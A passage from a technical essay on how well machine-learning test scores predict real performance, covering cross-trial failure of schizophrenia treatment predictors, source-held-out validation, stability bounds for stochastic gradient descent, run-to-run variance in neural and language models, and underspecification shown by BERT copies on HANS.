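| One trial, after training on the other four | 48.9% to 58.7% |

Ten-fold cross-validation removed much of the optimism in the first row, but its best score was still almost 20 points higher than any single-trial model scored on other trials.

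### The trial as a source

Suppose trial $j$ draws its patients from its own distribution $P_j$. A random split inside the trial then estimates $R_{P_j}(\hat f)$, the model's risk on more patients from $P_j$. A doctor elsewhere needs the risk under some other distribution. Calling a trial an ergodic component is an analogy, because patients do not form a time series and there is no known process that generates trials.

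On this account, a model should do well on new patients from its own trial and badly on patients from other trials. Training on four pooled trials should help predict the fifth only to the extent that it resembles them. The cross-validation scores and the scores on other trials fit this pattern. The scores on random halves fit it less well, since several models may have predicted little better on their own trial than on others.

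### Different patients, different measurements or overfitting

Different outcome measures probably didn't cause the failure, because the trials shared a scale and a four-week assessment, and the failure did not depend on the definition of success. Chekroud and colleagues suggested three reasons, which Inside Precision Medicine lists. The patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data or enough of them, or outcomes may depend on details of recruitment and treatment. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues expect performance to vary between settings for similar reasons, and add that populations and measurements change over time. Five trials are too few to tell whether the patients or the context caused the failure. The trial with a mean age of 70 also had its own recruitment and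 protocol, so any of the three could explain a failure there.

Overfitting is the most serious rival explanation. Hieronymus and colleagues suspected that the models had too many features for so few patients. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials of two related drugs and drew training and test patients from the pool at random, in the same numbers as Chekroud and colleagues had used. Differences between trials cannot explain a low score here, because the training and test sets include patients from the same trials. With 33 features (the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and drug or placebo), the elastic net reached a balanced accuracy of 0.58 and the random forest 0.61. Adding simulated, uninformative features, up to the original totals of 217 and 137, reduced these to 0.54 and 0.53.

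So a score of 54% on a new trial can occur without any difference between trials, and it is the high scores within single trials that need explaining. Judging by the training-set sizes that Hieronymus and colleagues report, the single trials had between about 100 and 480 patients. Chekroud and colleagues also tried 400 settings of the elastic net. If they reported the best setting's score, some of it was luck. Cory-Wright and Gómez tried to correct this selection effect.

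Hieronymus and colleagues concede that their result does not exclude differences between trials. They also used simulated features in place of real ones, such as blood tests, which might carry a little information. A sharper test would train one model on patients from trial A and another on equally many from trial B, then score both on new patients from B. If the second model did no better, the two trials would probably not differ in any way that mattered. The random halves of 2018 come close to this test, and their scores exceeded those on other trials by only a few points. But in the smallest trial a random half has about 50 patients, so a balanced accuracy near 50% has a standard error of at least 7 points.

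### Leaving out a whole source

Training an algorithm on all trials but one and testing it on the remaining trial estimates how it will do on a new trial, provided that new trials resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other. The number of independent units is then the number of trials. *Model validation in machine learning* applies the same rule to people, counting 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people as 30 units for any claim about new people.

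Let there be $G$ trials with $m$ patients each. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of model risk from trial to trial and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the loss from patient to patient. If we ignore the training data that the folds share, the score has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}.$$

With five trials of 300 patients each, an error rate of 40%, and a $\tau$ of 5 percentage points, the standard error is 2.6 points. Enrolling a hundred times as many patients in the same five trials would reduce it only to 2.2, whereas ten trials of 150 patients each, the same total, would reduce it to 2.0. Even if we knew the average exactly, the next trial's error rate would typically be 5 points away from it.

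Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used 103,438 ECG recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe to train and test four kinds of model that recognise 17 diagnoses and rhythms. Each source in turn stood in for a new hospital. They ran two kinds of cross-validation on the other four sources, one with random folds from the pooled data and one that left out a source at a time, and compared each score with the AUC on the fifth source.

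| Model | Random folds: average error | Random folds: typical miss | Source left out: average error | Source left out: typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.062 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | +0.068 | 0.076 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Random folds gave overly optimistic scores for every model. Leaving out sources removed nearly all of the bias except for the transformer, whose score became pessimistic. However, the errors varied more for three of the four models, and the transformer's typical error hardly shrank. Each figure is based on only five test sources. Some pessimism is expected, because the assessed models learn from three sources and the final one from four. In ordinary cross-validation, using more folds narrows that gap, but here more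 folds would require more hospitals.

### Whether the finding has held up

Later studies support the general warning, but the collapse to chance looks like an extreme case. In *CRC-TrustBench*, Zhang, Cidan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect colorectal cancer from the DNA of gut bacteria, using 1,953 samples from 15 studies in 10 countries. Their best model, a set of boosted trees, had an average AUC of 0.857 over 30 random splits, 0.827 when they held out whole studies and 0.821 when they held out whole countries. An elastic net's AUC fell further, from 0.842 to 0.809 and 0.782.

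Part of such a gap can arise because a model recognises which study a sample came from. One Indian study in the collection contributed 74 healthy people and no cancers, and another contributed 11 cancers and no healthy people. In a random split, a model that identifies the study from the bacteria classifies these people correctly without having learned anything about cancer. Identifying the study does not help to distinguish people within a single held-out study. Zhang and colleagues found that study and country could be predicted from the bacteria, but they caution that this does not prove that the cancer models used the information.

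Their results also show how imprecise such estimates are. The two single-class studies have no AUC. Resampling the other 13 gave an interval from 0.782 to 0.874 for the average AUC of 0.827, a width of 0.09, while the usual approximation gives about 0.04 for the same number of independent samples. The lowest AUC, 0.693, came from a study with 15 cancers and 15 healthy people, where test-set noise alone has a standard error of about 0.10.

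A model can also perform worse at a new hospital that works like the ones it was trained on. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* covers seven hospitals in one Chinese province that shared a surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow. The average AUC for identifying respiratory infections was 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 on a hospital left out of training, although the training sets held about 18,000 samples. By contrast, *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* describes Lasso models for 6,452 patients of three Dutch organisations, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80 both at the organisation where each model was trained and at the other two.

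The pessimistic result has held up only partly for schizophrenia. Hieronymus and colleagues trained a combination of five models on 33 features from 4,384 patients. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63 on random test sets and 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the scores fell within the ranges expected from random splits of the same size. Even if the trials did not differ, two or more scores would fall outside their ranges about a quarter of the time. The ranges are wide for small trials, so this comparison could have missed moderate differences between trials.

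Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on each of two quite different trials and tested them on the other. The first trial had 594 people with established schizophrenia, and the second had 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. The models predicted remission, meaning that the main symptoms were mild or absent after three months. The model from the first trial had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% under cross-validation and 63.5% in the second trial. The model from the second trial had 62.4% under cross-validation and 65.7% in the first. But neither trial yielded a transferable model for a 25% fall in symptoms, the outcome in Chekroud's 2018 analysis. Remission may be easier to predict because patients who start with mild symptoms are already close to it, although Coutts and colleagues found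 evidence that their remission models used more than initial severity.

### Scores that count only on average

Suppose a model does transfer and its average score is right. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) examines what such a score rewards. It starts from a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical rules with clinicians' judgement in predicting how people would behave. The rules were seldom worse and often better. A later meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons found the rules ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, and the clinicians substantially ahead in fewer than 6%.

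Recht's explanation is that averaging nearly decides the contest in advance. Sort $N$ patients by their recorded data $x$, and let $n_x$ patients share the data $x$, of whom a fraction $q_x$ recover. If patients with the same data get the same prediction $p(x)$, and $S(p, y)$ is the score for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, the average score is

$$\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big].$$

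The best $p(x)$ depends only on the rate $q_x$, and with squared error it equals $q_x$. So if past rates carried over, the best predictor would be a table of them. The choice of metric fixes the best procedure, which Recht calls metrical determinism.

The proof concerns the best rule in hindsight, but a real rule has to take its rates from earlier patients. In Chekroud and colleagues' study, the rates learned from four trials had almost no predictive value in the fifth. The proof also assumes the clinician knows only $x$. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A clinician who notices the leg will predict better than the table that evening. Meehl answered that we can count how often such hunches come true, which means scoring the clinician on average too.

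A respectable average score can be of little use for predicting one patient's response. In the placebo-controlled trials that Hieronymus and colleagues pooled, 36% of patients on antipsychotics were in remission after four weeks. At that rate, if a model correctly classified 60% of the patients who will remit and 60% of those who will not, 46% of patients with a favourable prediction would remit, compared with 27% of the others. A patient with a favourable prediction would still be more likely than not to remain ill, and the score would not help a doctor tell which patients will be the exceptions.

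The average can also hide differences between groups. The first remission model of Coutts and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 71.0% for men and 63.3% for women. Statistical rules work well for multiple-choice questions about simple actions, and Recht does not conclude that doctors should ignore them. But a doctor or a judge may weigh benefits that the score omits, and Recht argues that a decision's effect on the person it concerns matters more to that person than its effect on the average.

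## Neural networks whose training never settles

A random forest is complete once the algorithm has grown its last tree, so the clinical studies had definite models to test. Neural network training seldom has such an endpoint. The developer stops at some step, but the weights, the numbers that determine the network's predictions, would keep changing if training continued. The test score therefore depends on the stopping point and the random seed as well as the data. An analyst can average scores over the steps of one run or over many runs, and may have to use that average to estimate how the one network the developer keeps will perform.

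### A stability bound that grows with training

Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. Training starts from random weights $w_0$. At step $t$ the procedure picks a training example $z_{i_t}$ at random and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_{i_t}).$$

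The step size $\alpha_t$, also called the learning rate, controls how far the weights move. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the data.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the uniform stability of this procedure, meaning the largest change in loss on any test point after replacing one training example. Their version averages the loss over seeds before comparing the two training sets. They assume that the loss is convex in the weights, like a bowl with no separate valleys. When the weights move by one unit, the loss may change by at most $L$ and its gradient by at most $s$. If no step size exceeds $2/s$, then after $T$ steps the uniform stability is at most

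$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

The proof follows two runs side by side.

1. Train twice with the same seed, on two data sets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and pick positions in the data in the same order.
2. At most steps, both runs pick an example that the data sets share. On a convex loss, a step of the permitted size never moves two sets of weights further apart.
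3. With probability $1/n$, the step falls on the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\alpha_t L$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$.
4. Adding up the steps gives an expected distance of at most $(2L/n)\sum\alpha_t$, and the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance.

With 50,000 examples, $L = 1$ and a constant step size of 0.01, each epoch adds 0.02 to the bound. After ten epochs, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 0.2. After fifty, the bound is 1, which is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. More data doesn't lower the bound if the step size and the number of epochs stay fixed, because the number of steps grows in proportion to $n$.

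The bound stops growing if the loss curves upward everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Each step on a shared training example then brings the two runs closer together, so earlier differences shrink, and the bound is $2L^2/(cn)$ however long training lasts. With $c = 0.01$, the bound in this case is 0.004.

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a step on a shared example can push two sets of weights apart by a factor of up to $1 + \alpha_t s$. With $s = 1$ and a step size of 0.01, a small distance can grow by up to 1% per step, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. The two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, but this helps the bound only during the first epoch, and by the end of that epoch the bound is about 1.

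Hardt and colleagues get a better bound when the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. With $\alpha_t = 1/t$ and $L = s = 1$, the bound grows like $\sqrt{T}/n$ and is only 0.04 after ten epochs. But by then the step size has fallen to 0.000002, so the network has practically stopped learning.

Their experiments suggest that the non-convex theory is too pessimistic. They trained pairs of networks with the same seed on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the weights grew less than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error.

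### Averaging over the steps of a run

Networks can have very different weights and still perform equally well, so a bound on the distance between their weights can be useless for predicting performance. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, 2022) trained four copies of VGG16, an image classifier with sixteen layers of weights, from four random starting points. They used a constant step size of 0.01 and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The weights never settled, and a two-dimensional map of the second layer's weights showed that the four runs followed different paths. However, the running averages of their test accuracies converged to the same value.

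The weights do not appear to be ergodic, in the exact sense of the word. Each run explores its own region, as a sequence from the heads coin never shows the tails coin. Chandramoorthy and colleagues assume that the loss is better behaved. For a given training set $S$, they assume that the time average

$$\langle \ell_z\rangle_S = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(w_t, z)$$

exists for every example $z$ and is the same for almost every starting point $w_0$. One reason to find this plausible is that many different weights give the same predictions. Renumbering the units in a layer, for instance, changes the weights but not the function that the network computes.

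The four runs are weak evidence for the assumption. They agree in accuracy over 10,000 images, but the assumption is about each image separately. Two runs could always have equal accuracy and still make their errors on different images.

Statistical algorithmic stability is uniform stability with time averages in place of final losses. An algorithm has it with coefficient $\beta$ if

$$\big|\langle \ell_z\rangle_S - \langle \ell_z\rangle_{S'}\big| \le \beta$$

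for every example $z$ and all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. If training converges to a fixed point, this is ordinary uniform stability. If it doesn't, the new condition can hold where the old one fails. Suppose the loss on some image alternates for ever between 0.2 and 0.4, and replacing one training example shifts the alternation by a step. The two losses then differ by 0.2 at every step, but both time averages are 0.3.

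Let $\bar R_S$ be the time-averaged loss on new data, $\hat R_S$ the time-averaged loss on the training data and $M$ the largest possible loss. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\bar R_S \le \hat R_S + \beta + 2(n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a $\beta$ of $1/n$ adds 0.024 to the training loss, while a $\beta$ of 0.001 adds 0.62. The inequality limits the average risk over the whole run, but a developer who stops at one step keeps one network, whose risk may be higher or lower than that average.

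Chandramoorthy and colleagues also explain what makes $\beta$ small. Suppose the distribution of the loss approaches its long-run form by a factor $\lambda < 1$ at each step. Replacing one training example disturbs the average step by an amount of order $1/n$. A disturbance from $t$ steps ago has shrunk by a factor $\lambda^t$, so the total is of order

$$\frac{1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots}{n} = \frac{1}{n(1-\lambda)}.$$

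The bound on $\beta$ does not grow with training time. The argument resembles the one for a steadily curved bowl, except that the forgetting happens in the distribution of the loss rather than in the weights. Slower forgetting makes the bound larger, and raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.999 increases it a hundredfold.

$\lambda$ is difficult to measure directly, so the experiments used the autocorrelation of the test loss instead, which reflects how strongly the loss at one epoch is related to the loss some epochs later. Chandramoorthy and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 labels with a probability of 0, 10, 17, 25 or 50% and trained a ResNet18 network from ten starting points at each level. Ranking the noise levels by autocorrelation gave the same order as ranking them by the gap between test and training loss. The gap was smaller at 50% noise than at intermediate levels because the network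 could no longer fit its training labels. In a more direct test, they trained 45 pairs of networks at each noise level, using data sets that differed in one example within each pair. The difference in time-averaged test loss between the paired networks grew with the noise.

These results cover five noise levels on one data set. The autocorrelation measure divides by the squared mean of the loss rather than its variance, so it rises even if the loss only fluctuates more widely. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a link between fluctuating test loss and poor generalisation than for the specific role of forgetting. The paper presents the link as a rough heuristic.

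### Where the time average depends on the start

The ergodicity assumption can fail at small learning rates. Suppose the loss has two valleys, one with a minimum of 0.1 and the other with a minimum of 0.3. A run with small steps stays in whichever valley it enters first, so its average loss over time is about 0.1 or 0.3, depending on where it started. Larger steps let a run cross between the valleys, and with enough crossings every run ends up with the same average.

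Chandramoorthy and colleagues illustrate this with functions of a single weight that have several minima. At small step sizes, gradient descent from 100 random starting points converged to different minima. As the step size increased, the runs became periodic and then chaotic. In the chaotic range, the rate at which neighbouring runs separated no longer appeared to depend on the starting point.

Developers commonly reduce the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which makes the network settle wherever it happens to be. The theory doesn't apply in this case because it assumes a learning rate that stays above zero, so researchers have to measure experimentally how much the finished networks differ from one another.

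### How much finished runs differ

Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, trained a small nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed between runs and lowering the learning rate steadily to zero in each run. The average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. For most of the benchmark's history, the two leading published methods have been less than one point apart.

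Over 8,000 runs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when the order of the data and the random alterations of the images, such as flips, also varied. Jordan also multiplied one randomly chosen initial weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. The spread therefore comes from the sensitivity of training itself, so fixing one source of randomness doesn't remove it.

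In Jordan's experiment, however, a change later in training caused less disagreement. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) likewise found that altering a single weight early in training reliably made two otherwise identical networks diverge, but the same alteration later did not.

Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves to find out whether lucky seeds give better networks. After 64 epochs, the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half was only 0.02 points above average on the second. Choosing the best of many seeds by test score would have gained almost nothing on new images.

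In the published version, Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, turns this observation into an estimate of the variance of model risk. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify test image $i$, out of $m$ images. If the runs' errors on different images were unrelated, the test error would have variance $\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ across runs. Any excess means that errors on different images tend to rise and fall together, so some networks really are better than others. The unbiased estimate is

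$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(R) = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The networks' errors on different images were nearly independent, as one pair of images illustrates. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. The share that classified both correctly was 21.83%, close to the 21.97% expected if the errors were independent. The table lists standard deviations across runs, in percentage points.

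| Training procedure | Test score | Model risk (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, same task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the fully trained image classifiers, model risk hardly varied with the seed, and almost all of the spread in scores was noise from a finite test set. For the briefly trained classifier and for BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, most of the spread came from differences in model risk between seeds.

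The CIFAR-10 network has unstable predictions but a stable risk, as the parity rule does. But all of the parity rule's predictions flip together, which ruins its leave-one-out score. The network's changes are scattered almost independently over the images, so they nearly cancel in an average over 10,000 of them. Similar cancelling may also explain why Hardt and colleagues were right to average over seeds in their definition of stability. Replacing one training image probably changes which runs get a given test image right, but it may barely change the share that do.

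In the same data, Chandramoorthy's assumption fails when the learning rate falls to zero. Each run stops changing with the first of the two images classified either correctly or incorrectly, so the time average of the loss on that image depends on the seed. The accuracy over all images hardly depends on the seed.

Some of the noise is unavoidable. In a task with two classes, suppose a share $q$ of runs assigns an image to class 1. Neural networks are roughly calibrated, meaning that about a share $q$ of all images with that $q$ really belong to class 1. A single run then misclassifies such images with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the variance of its error across runs is half that, $q(1-q)$. If model risk doesn't vary, the variance of the test error across runs is therefore the error rate divided by $2m$, where $m$ is the number of test images. At a 10% error rate on 10,000 images, the standard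 deviation is 0.22 percentage points. Jordan found that the formula closely predicted the spread on 511 two-class tasks, and an analyst can apply it after a single run.

Finished networks differ more on data unlike their training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of model risk was 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind but 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Doubling the learning rate from its best value of 0.5 also raised the variance of model risk about fivefold. Chandramoorthy and colleagues expect larger steps to make runs more alike, but their prediction is for a constant learning rate, whereas Jordan's falls to zero.

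### Asking how often one method wins

Jordan kept the training data fixed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had compared the seed with other sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and language understanding. They varied each source separately, 200 times. Resampling the data, which changed both the training and the test examples, caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the random choices in tuning a network's settings caused about as much as the initial weights. The spread from resampling was close to what the size of the test set alone would produce, which fits Jordan's later finding.

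Many researchers tune the settings once, then report an average over several seeds on one fixed data split. Because the scores share a split and tuned settings, they are correlated, like scores from cross-validation folds, and extra runs cannot reduce the variance of their average below a certain level. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at most about as precise as averaging two fully independent runs. When they varied everything except the tuning, averaging 100 runs was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning for each run.

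To compare two methods, they recommend training $A$ and $B$ on the same random splits and recording the share of splits on which $A$ scores higher. The analyst accepts $A$ as better if a confidence interval for that share lies entirely above 0.5 and extends above 0.75. If scores from independent runs are normal with equal spread, winning 75% of the time corresponds to an average lead of about 0.95 standard deviations.

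They simulated the error rates of three ways of deciding:

| Way of deciding | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins over 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The second row looks bad mainly because of its threshold. A method had to lead by about two standard deviations of a single run, no matter how many runs were averaged. That is the typical size of a published improvement. A threshold adjusted to the number of runs would miss fewer real improvements.

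Counting how many splits each model wins also suits someone who will train only once. In Eve and colleagues' comparison of language models, XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits, but BERT had the higher mean.

### Run-to-run variation in recent language models

The networks in these studies are small by the standards of 2026, when a large training run can be too expensive to repeat. In the language models that have been measured, the spread depends heavily on the stage of training and on the test.

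*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty pre-training runs, in which models learn to predict text, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly over eight seeds, even with the data order fixed, for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was relatively stable.

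An average over many tasks hides part of this variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights from three seeds. The average downstream scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but scores on a grammar test spread over 1.6 points. Individual predictions vary much more. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) perturbed the weights by a relative $10^{-5}$ at a sensitive point in pre-training. After 200 more steps, the validation loss was close to that of the unperturbed run, but the model's most likely next token differed in 35.7% of cases and its benchmark answers in 16.2%.

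Fine-tuning, which adapts a pre-trained model to a task, can be far less predictable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds per task and found standard deviations in accuracy from about 0.3 points on one task to 4.3 on another. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Meta's Llama-2 was fine-tuned on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One seed lost no accuracy, another lost 11% and a third collapsed entirely, so the mean of the three runs does not represent any of them.

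*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark, about ±3.4 points, with the variation between fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed, which was roughly twice as large. All the runs answered the same questions, so if their errors were unrelated, chance differences between their answers would produce no more spread than the sampling error. The larger spread suggests real differences in model risk, as with BERT-Large.

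Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, now often follows fine-tuning. Its results can vary between runs by a negligible amount or by more than most claimed improvements. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained an agent with 35 billion weights from the same starting checkpoint with three random seeds, and the runs succeeded on 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8% of tasks. In *WinDOM* (2026), three runs of a small model that locates items on a computer screen scored within 0.9 points of one another on each of three tests. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds.

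That difference determines how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a true gain $\Delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds, each method needs about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. With $\sigma$ at 5 points, *What Broke & Why* puts the requirement at 16 seeds per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain, and notes that many published gains are about 2 points. With the 1-point spread of the *MLToolBench* runs, four seeds would be enough for a 2-point gain.

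A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an analyst has to separate evaluation noise from training noise before comparing seeds. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated nine fixed models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in accuracy. One of the tests had only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by about 3 points. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined labels that sort training problems by difficulty for a given model. Two models trained with different seeds often disagreed on the labels, but evaluating one model twice, with 32 answers per problem, produced about 81% as much disagreement. Sampling more answers per problem reduces this noise without further training.

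Comparing two methods on the same seeds, as Bouthillier and colleagues compare them on the same splits, can make a small gain convincing. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a new method that beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three seeds, while each method's scores varied by only about half a point between seeds. *QLPO* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.0 for another method and 68.7 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so the gain in accuracy could easily be noise. That method also shortened the model's answers by 27%, much more than the variation between seeds.

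*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how a single seed can mislead. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its new method solved 8.6% at the first attempt with the main experiment's seed, against 7.6% for GRPO. With the other two seeds, GRPO was ahead by 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. When each model had 256 attempts per problem, the new method led on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win on all three seeds one time in eight, so the size and consistency of its lead are better evidence than the number of wins.

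## Language models with equal test scores and different learned rules

The image classifiers in Jordan's experiments disagreed about individual pictures, but their disagreements were so scattered that the trained networks were about equally good. Disagreements can also be systematic. Two runs of the same training procedure may learn different rules that agree on nearly all ordinary data, but one run gets a whole class of unusual cases right while the other gets it wrong.

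McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that copies of the language model BERT with nearly equal test scores had learned different rules. They fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On 9,815 held-out pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

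McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This fails when the words have different roles in the two sentences. For each kind of failure, the table gives an invented pair of sentences and the copies' accuracies. In every pair, the first sentence does not imply the second.

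| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The nurse beside the pilot thanked the guard. | The guard thanked the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The nurse thanked the pilot who the guard called. | The pilot thanked the guard. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The nurse thanked the pilot and the guard. | The pilot thanked the guard. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
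| The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS accepts only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The copies averaged 19% on the swapped sentences, so they were mostly applying the shortcut. Nearly every copy applied it to passive sentences, and the mean of 1% there describes all of them well. The mean for the swapped sentences describes few of the copies, because the scores had a standard deviation of 17 points.

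*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. The analysis found one group that used syntax and did relatively well on word-overlap sentences, and another that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words and failed badly. The two groups lie in separate basins of the training loss, so they appear to be different solutions to the training problem.

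### Why the ordinary score misses the difference

The risks of two classifiers $f$ and $g$ can't differ by more than the share of examples on which their answers differ:

$$\left|R_P(f) - R_P(g)\right| \le \Pr\nolimits_P\big(f(X) \ne g(X)\big).$$

Suppose two rules give different answers on one ordinary pair in a thousand. That is about ten of the 9,815 held-out pairs, so the rules' scores differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points. On a test made only of such pairs, one rule could score 100% and the other 0%. Cross-validation would not help tell the rules apart, because every fold would contain about the same small share of these pairs.

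Two BERT copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out pairs on average. If the remaining disagreements were unrelated from pair to pair, the scores would have a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.069}{2 \times 9{,}815}} \approx 0.0019,$$

or 0.19 points. A hundred such scores would typically span 0.9 points, and the actual span was 1.2. The copies' ordinary scores therefore differ by little more than scattered disagreements would produce.

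Most definitions of algorithmic stability share this limitation, because they also draw the new test example from $P$. An algorithm can satisfy them and still behave unpredictably on sentences that $P$ rarely produces. The exception, uniform stability, is not useful for classifiers with hard labels. The learned rules are loosely analogous to ergodic components, since each trained model follows one rule and testing that model further does not reveal the others.

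### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. They contrast this with a structural failure, where a shortcut improves the held-out score, so identically trained models should all show the same defect. If the procedure is underspecified, some models have the defect and others don't, depending on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

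Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. Both $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ give growth of 0.1 per day. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 1.5% in the second. A procedure that fits only early cases can return either pair, depending on its starting values.

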